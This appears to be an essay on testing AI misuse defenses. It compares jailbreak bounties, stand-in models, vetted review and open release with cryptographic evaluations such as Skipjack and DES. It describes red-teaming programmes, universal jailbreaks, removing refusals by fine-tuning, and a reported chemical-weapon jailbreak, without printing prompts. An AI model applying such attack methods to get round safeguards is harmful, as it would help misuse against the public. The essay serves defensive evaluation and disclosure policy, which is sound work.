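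The problem with this comparison is that its baseline changes as new models are released. Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a "moving target", and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. Suppose ten developers each release, in turn, a model that scores three points higher than the best one available. Each developer can truthfully say that its model added very little, but together they have raised the best available score by thirty points.

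Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of argument more generally. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier literature already contains most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ask what they would like the whole field to do. One way to follow this advice would be to judge each publication against a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could achieve with an internet search and no model.

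That starting point is also hard to measure. Marks mentions a version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned on virology texts, that helped people at a hackathon plan how to obtain and release a dangerous influenza virus. He adds that nobody knows how much worse they would have done with only the internet, so the exercise doesn't show whether the model added any risk.

The argument that release adds little risk is nearly decisive when the undefended model is already public. TAR, for example, was applied to a Llama model that anyone could download without it. An attacker who broke TAR got back roughly the model that Meta had published. Most releases of this kind can't give attackers a new capability, although other people might still learn a useful attack method or trust the defense too much.

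Another argument for release is that secrecy hides flaws from defenders. Marks warns that if people who find flaws in ciphers always kept them secret, undiscovered and unrepaired flaws would pile up until a criminal found them. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) disputes the view that releasing models does more harm than good, provided that open models stay well behind those of the leading companies.

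*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models at one level of capability would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year, with a lot of uncertainty. The author still thinks the benefits would outweigh this harm, because open models would reduce later risks, above all the risk of losing control of AI. Even so, the author would not actively argue for releasing such models, and thinks that releasing more capable ones would do more harm than good.

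These arguments support releasing some models, with or without a defense. They give much less support to releasing a dangerous model to test its defense, because researchers could learn most of the same things from an already public model.

Critics also question the comparison with biology. A pathogen attacks human bodies, which scientists have studied for centuries, and governments have treaties, reporting systems and laboratory rules for dealing with it. A misused AI model could help attack computers, banks, elections or bodies, and few comparable rules exist, so lessons from biosecurity may not apply to AI. But this is a poor argument for releasing models more freely, because if the critics are right, some AI misuse would be even harder to prepare for. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to compare AI with several fields seems better than choosing one.

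### Testing defenses on stand-in models

Outsiders could attack a defense without receiving a dangerous model if developers applied it to a harmless stand-in. There are roughly three ways to make one, and researchers have tried them all. Developers can use a model too small to do much damage, as *Deep Ignorance* did with models of 6.9 billion weights. They can have the model guard a harmless secret, such as the random string used in the SaTML competition. Or they can have it guard knowledge that resembles dangerous knowledge, as *The Jailbreak Tax* did by training models to refuse school mathematics.

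Cryptographers do something similar when they attack ciphers with some of the rounds removed. They have good reason to expect that a cipher with more rounds will be at least as strong. Suppose each round uses an independent key. Someone attacking a seven-round cipher can add an eighth round herself, using a key she picks. If she had an attack on eight rounds, she could use it to break seven, so eight rounds can't be much easier to break than seven. AES derives all its round keys from one short key, so this isn't a proof for AES, but it explains why cryptographers take results on the smaller version seriously.

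A cipher with fewer rounds should be easier to attack than the full cipher, but no equivalent argument shows that a small language model is easier to attack than the large one it stands in for. The larger model may learn from fewer examples, which would help an attacker who wants to teach it something dangerous, so the small model can be harder to attack. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more efficiently need their training data filtered more extensively.

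The available evidence on whether results carry over to larger models is limited and not very encouraging. In the experiments on Anthropic's models, jailbreaks reduced the weakest model's accuracy far more than the strongest model's. Someone who had tested only the weakest would have greatly overestimated how much a jailbreak damages a capable model. Results can also fail to carry over between models of about the same size. The defense VAA worked on Zephyr but let harmfulness rise considerably on the similarly sized Qwen 3.

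The two filtering experiments were too different to allow a direct comparison between a small model and a large one. Filtering worked well on the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI also filtered the data for gpt-oss, a model about 17 times larger, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. After the researchers removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology.

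Filtering may work less well on larger models, but the more likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little data. A model trained on half as many texts about a subject can still learn most of it. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and they complain that developers often don't say how much data they removed. Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing texts. Training the same model at several sizes, with several amounts of filtering, would help distinguish these explanations.

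Harmless secrets raise a different problem, because tricks that protect a string, such as decoys, may do little to protect a whole subject. Harmless knowledge that resembles dangerous knowledge makes a more realistic test, as long as it triggers the defense. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless questions, and only one of the company's own four tests made the released gpt-oss refuse very often. The other three could measure what the model knew but could hardly have tested its refusals. Training a model to refuse a harmless subject avoids this problem. For defenses that remove knowledge, developers could invent a scientific subject, teach it to a model and then try to remove it. The invented subject would have to be about as complicated as the real one and as closely connected to useful knowledge, or it would be easier to remove.

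Tests on stand-ins, such as a small model or a harmless subject, are probably better for rejecting defenses than for approving them. If Qi and colleagues can break a defense on a small model using its designers' own code, the designers need a very good reason to expect it to work on a larger one. A defense that survives may have done so only because the stand-in was easier to defend.

To find out whether a success carries over, researchers could test the same defense on models of increasing size and look for a trend. Suppose that attackers need 8,000 training steps to restore some harmless knowledge in a model with 1 billion weights, 4,000 steps with 4 billion and 2,000 with 16 billion. These invented figures fit the formula

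steps = 8,000 / √N,

where *N* is the number of weights in billions. For a model with 256 billion weights, it predicts only 500 steps, so a test on the smallest model would have made the defense look 16 times stronger. The developer could check the prediction privately by having the large model guard the same harmless knowledge. If attackers in the company needed far fewer than 500 steps, the developer would know that the trend was unreliable before releasing any large model with that defense.

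## Would a bug bounty or vetted reviewers do instead of public release?

A developer can have outsiders attack a defended model without publishing it. In a bug bounty, the developer pays people who find flaws and report them privately. In a vetted review, a few chosen experts examine the model, usually after promising to keep its details confidential. Either method can find flaws while the model stays on the developer's servers, but the public learns much less than it would from a cipher competition because the developer usually decides what the outsiders may say afterwards.

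### How a bug bounty works

A software company starts a bug bounty by publishing its scope, which lists the systems people may attack and the flaws the company will pay for. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, normally with a working demonstration so the company can check it. The company pays a reward based on how serious the flaw is, then repairs the flaw. The finder may publish the details after an agreed delay.

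A bounty run this way follows coordinated disclosure. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* contrasts this with full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once and attackers may use the flaw before anyone can repair it. Researchers still want the details published eventually, so that everyone affected learns about the flaw.

For ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that exposes a customer's account, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. On HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for many companies, Anthropic also says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

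All of this assumes the owner can repair the flaw, which is true of a hosted model but not of open weights that people have already downloaded. A bounty on an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release. Attackers can usually send only text to a hosted model, so even a well-run bounty on one doesn't test whether a defense would survive fine-tuning.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties

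Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of two challenges, one for invited participants and one open to the public. The classifiers are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of allowed and forbidden subjects.

The first challenge tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation, so it was impractical for a product.

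Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to try to break its defenses, this time by getting it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Partway through the week it had promised $30,000 in prizes, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. It also published their names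 and a general description of the methods that worked.

Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. The grader was another language model, and it made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most participants ran it again, and Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

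OpenAI has run a series of similar bounties on biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made ChatGPT Agent answer all ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same rewards two months later for a newer model. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and kept the top reward at $25,000. That July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000.

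Only approved applicants could take part in these programs, and all had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. For the first three, the agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message, according to the announcements. The announcements include no results, and participants can't publish their own without OpenAI's consent.

Anthropic's later bounties are also less open than its demonstration. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited selected researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet released, for up to $25,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes an ongoing program that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals harmful biological information. Participants get free access to a model guarded by Anthropic's current classifiers. They may tell people that the program exists and that they belong to it, but without permission they may not discuss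 any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed, or describe the questions, classifiers or models. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

### What does it mean if nobody wins?

A defense that survives 3,000 hours of attacks sounds strong, but the demonstration suggests caution. Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *t* hours is then

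e^(−rt).

The demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3000/3700), or about 44%. So a system no stronger than the one in the demonstration could easily have finished the first challenge with no universal jailbreak. The two systems and sets of questions differed, so this isn't an estimate of the prototype's strength. The calculation also treats every hour of attack as equally valuable, which is doubtful.

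Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer whose company had a cipher, Twofish, in the AES competition, criticized cracking contests in *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998). In these contests, companies offered a prize for breaking their product and then advertised that nobody had claimed it. One of his three objections was that nobody can tell how much useful analysis a contest produces. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, he asked, is that 1,000 hours of analysis, or did they all try the same things? He added that they may not even be competent.

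He also objected to the rules of many contests, which hid the algorithm and accepted only one kind of success. Cryptanalysts normally know the algorithm and can report anything from a theoretical weakness to a complete break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person who could read it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly.

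Schneier's third objection was that prizes rarely attract good attackers. At a conservative $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for 80 hours, which he thought was too little time even to study the code. A contestant can also do the work and lose to someone faster. He thought skilled people were better off doing paid analysis or studying systems they could write a paper about.

The AI bounties avoid some of these problems. Participants attack the actual system, and the companies say fairly clearly what counts as winning. But participants usually can't inspect the filters, and a method that gets answers to four of OpenAI's five questions earns only what OpenAI chooses to pay. The pay is also modest. Anthropic's demonstration paid about $15 per hour of participants' time, and 335 of the 339 participants received nothing. OpenAI's $50,000 would buy 400 hours at Schneier's 1998 rate. Some people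 attack models out of curiosity or for reputation, but a nondisclosure agreement removes much of the reputational motive.

Schneier made exceptions for contests on problems that researchers already wanted to solve, such as factoring large numbers. He also defended his own company's contest, which offered $10,000 for the best attack on Twofish by an outsider. The company published the whole algorithm and didn't define what an attack had to achieve. An AI company could reward the most informative partial attack, even one that got past only one of several filters. Cryptographers learn about a cipher's safety margin from attacks on versions with fewer rounds, and a prize that goes only to a universal jailbreak gives people little reason to look for similar partial attacks on AI defenses.

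These objections apply much more to using a contest as evidence that a defense is strong than to using it to find flaws. A working jailbreak is useful to the company even if the rules were unfair and most of the participants were beginners. Anthropic learned about a real weakness from its demonstration. A bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret, especially when outsiders don't know how many people tried.

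### Reporting a jailbreak that works on several models

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, so a nondisclosure agreement with one company can keep a flaw from the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that such agreements don't clearly allow a participant to report the same jailbreak elsewhere. In August 2026, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite procedure for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programs they had for reporting security flaws.

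In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which give users no way to describe a method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google's argument because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also suspect that some companies fear lawsuits, since a record of a reported danger could help prove negligence.

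Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements, under which researchers would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but could describe their work in general terms after the company repairs the flaw or after a fixed period. Researchers could also inform governments and any other company whose models have the same flaw. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that accepts reports all year, grades them on a common scale and alerts every affected company at once. It would also publish how often people find jailbreaks and how long companies take to fix them.

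CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws in much this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool will help only if the AI companies choose to cooperate. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organization that tests models for developers, so both have a professional interest in easier reporting. Still, the terms they criticize are in the companies' own announcements.

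A common severity scale would help because the company that receives a report has an incentive to call it minor. In 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of a reported jailbreak for cyberattacks. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and concluded that many less capable models could find the same software flaws. One of Fable 5's answers also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could do too. These findings are a good reason to consider the incident less serious, but outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests.

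According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic then began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale. Anthropic's published draft has five levels, from 0 to 4. The level is based on the sum of scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can learn about it. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools, the level is 0.

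Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have received a high rating then, but would get 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Such a rating is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a poor way to compare defenses, because it can fall to 0 as other tools improve, even if the defense is still just as broken.

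After the incident, Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing, and can tell other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic was more open here than in its biology bounty because of government pressure, and that the severity of the risk had little to do with it. The case for secrecy is probably stronger in biology, but this doesn't explain why participants in that bounty can't say, even in general terms, that they found a jailbreak and Anthropic fixed it.

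### Skipjack and its five reviewers

Cryptography has an example of vetted review. In April 1993, the US government announced a plan for encrypting sensitive but unclassified communications that would let police listen in with legal authorization. Each device would contain a Clipper chip, and two separate agents would each hold part of the chip's key. The chip used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Because the public couldn't examine the cipher, the government promised to show it to respected outside experts and let them report what they found.

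Five people accepted the invitation, from a national laboratory, a university and three companies. One of them, Walter Tuchman, had led the IBM team that developed DES. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes two three-day meetings, in June and July, with some individual work in between. Skipjack's designer explained the whole cipher to the panel and gave the reasons for each feature. Denning ran tests at the NSA, whose staff helped with the programming. The panel finished its report on 28 July, about five weeks after its first meeting.

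The panel first considered an attacker who tries every key. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than DES's. If the price of computing power halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for a Skipjack key search to become as cheap as a DES key search was in 1993.

Ruling out faster attacks was harder. An evaluation as large as the NSA's own, or as those others had done on DES, would have taken many person-years, and the panel admitted that it didn't have time for one. It concentrated instead on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. The NSA said that dozens of its evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel also ran statistical tests and looked for weaknesses that a few known methods could exploit. It concluded that there was "no significant risk" from a faster attack.

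Skipjack met Kerckhoffs's original requirement, as far as the panel could tell. The reviewers assumed that an attacker knew the algorithm, and they concluded that publishing it wouldn't endanger anyone's messages. The government kept it secret instead to prevent people from building compatible devices without the police access, and to prevent other countries from learning how the NSA designs ciphers.

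The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher in June 1998. According to Schneier's *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review*, the agency wanted a software version of Fortezza, an encryption product that used Skipjack, and declassifying the cipher was the only way to get one. Academic cryptographers began publishing results almost immediately. By 1999, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key.

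Their attack was a variation on differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. Brickell and colleagues had checked Skipjack against the usual form, which looks for differences that appear unusually often, but Biham, Biryukov and Shamir looked for differences that can never appear. The attacker guesses part of the key and uses it to undo the outer rounds of the cipher. A guess that implies an impossible difference in the middle must be wrong, so the attacker discards it, and with enough pairs few guesses remain.

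The attack was far from practical, and a decade later researchers still knew of no attack on all 32 rounds, so the panel's conclusion about the full cipher held up. But the panel had not told the public how close an attacker could get. Outside cryptographers showed within about a year of seeing the algorithm that Skipjack had a margin of one round in 32, compared with three in ten for AES. They also developed a new method of attack, which others then used on other ciphers.

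The plan also had a flaw outside the algorithm. The panel had put off its assessment of the whole system, including the arrangements for police access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype device. Each message carried a field that let the police recover the key, and the receiving device accepted the field if it passed a 16-bit check. Blaze showed that a user could try random values until one passed, which takes about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the police couldn't read. Blaze found this without knowing how Skipjack worked, much as someone can jailbreak a hosted model without seeing its weights.

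### DES, a public cipher with a secret explanation

The government published the DES algorithm but not the reasons for its design. IBM developed the cipher in the 1970s with advice from the NSA. Much of its strength comes from eight small tables, called S-boxes, which replace one group of bits with another. IBM and the NSA didn't explain how they had chosen the tables' values, and critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

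Around 1990, Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked surprisingly badly on DES compared with similar ciphers. Most changes to DES's tables made the cipher weaker. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, published the design criteria and explained that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the attack would have worked on many other ciphers.

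The secrecy had therefore protected a method of attack, and the suspicions about the tables appear to have been wrong. It also left other designers building ciphers for some 15 years without knowing about a technique that could break them. The private knowledge of IBM's team had limits too, as the team had apparently not prepared for linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. This attack could find a DES key from about 2⁴³ messages and their encryptions, whereas trying every key means testing up to 2⁵⁶ keys.

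Outsiders could do all this work because they had the algorithm. They didn't need the designers' reasons, although knowing them would have ended a long argument. An AI company that wants outside review might likewise keep private some details of how it built a defense, as long as reviewers can attack the finished defense. Publishing an explanation without giving reviewers the defense would be much less useful.

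### Vetted reviewers for AI

Government institutes and private organizations already test AI models before release. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and two companies attacked some prototypes of Anthropic's classifiers. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for several developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in its experience, developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

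Reviewers can learn more about a model if the company lets them examine its inner workings. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the values the model computes along the way, and white-box access includes everything. At an intermediate level, evaluators can run any procedure on the weights but can't copy them.

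That intermediate level could be a good substitute for releasing a dangerous model. Vetted reviewers could fine-tune a defended model on the company's machines and leave the altered weights there. This would test tamper resistance, which a text-only bounty can't do, and the company could still cancel the release. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the company's premises but think this isn't feasible at present. Remote access is risky because someone who breaks into the connection might steal the model.

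The two sides also want to keep things from each other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, express the problem with sets. Let P_D be what the developer wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the developer. Let P_E and R_D be the same with the roles reversed. They have a mutual privacy problem if

P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅,

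so that each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, evaluators often need a version of the model without safeguards, which developers are reluctant to share because of the harm it could cause. Evaluators want to hide their test questions, while the developer may need to know what they are doing with its model.

Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a company could have one version of a model tested and sell another. It might do this because the safest version may not be the most useful. They suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. The company could, for instance, publish a short fingerprint of the weights file. Users of a hosted model would still have to trust that the company was running that file, unless someone inspected its servers.

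A developer could also give the weights to a limited group. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which how openly a developer shares a model depends on its assessed risks and the evidence that it is safe. Universities could then study a model that would be too dangerous to publish. But every recipient's copy could leak. If 50 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of losing theirs in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 40%. A license would be a weak safeguard. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the license forbade it.

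Rules on outside evaluation have been fairly weak so far. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI included outside evaluation, as Bucknall and colleagues note, but signing the final code is voluntary. In 2026, some AI companies promised to accept outside audits and embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could see far more than a bounty participant and have much longer than the Skipjack panel's five weeks. How much the public benefits will depend on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

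The Skipjack report is a reasonable minimum for what such evaluators should publish. It named the reviewers and described their access, their tests and the analysis they didn't have time to do, so a careful reader could tell that its finding of "no significant risk" relied largely on the NSA's own work. A participant in one of the biology bounties would have needed the company's permission to publish that much.

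### The four methods compared

The table describes each method in its usual form. Individual programs vary, as Anthropic's public demonstration and its private biology bounty show.

| | Open competition | Bug bounty | Vetted review | Release for attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Anyone, including rival designers | Approved applicants, sometimes anyone | A few chosen experts | Anyone |
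| What they see | The full design and code, but no users' keys | Usually only the hosted system's answers | Anything from answers to the full design | The weights, the code and the claim |
| What they may publish | Everything | Often nothing about AI jailbreaks without permission | Whatever their agreement allows | Everything, though dangerous details may call for restraint |
| Whether the owner can repair a flaw | Yes, or withdraw the scheme before anyone uses it | Yes, if the owner hosts the system | Yes, if the review comes before release | Only in later versions |
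| What an outsider may conclude if it survives | It has resisted every published attack, and others can measure its margin | Little, unless the company reports who tried and for how long | As much as the reviewers' independence, time and report justify | It has resisted every published attack, but someone may have kept a break secret |
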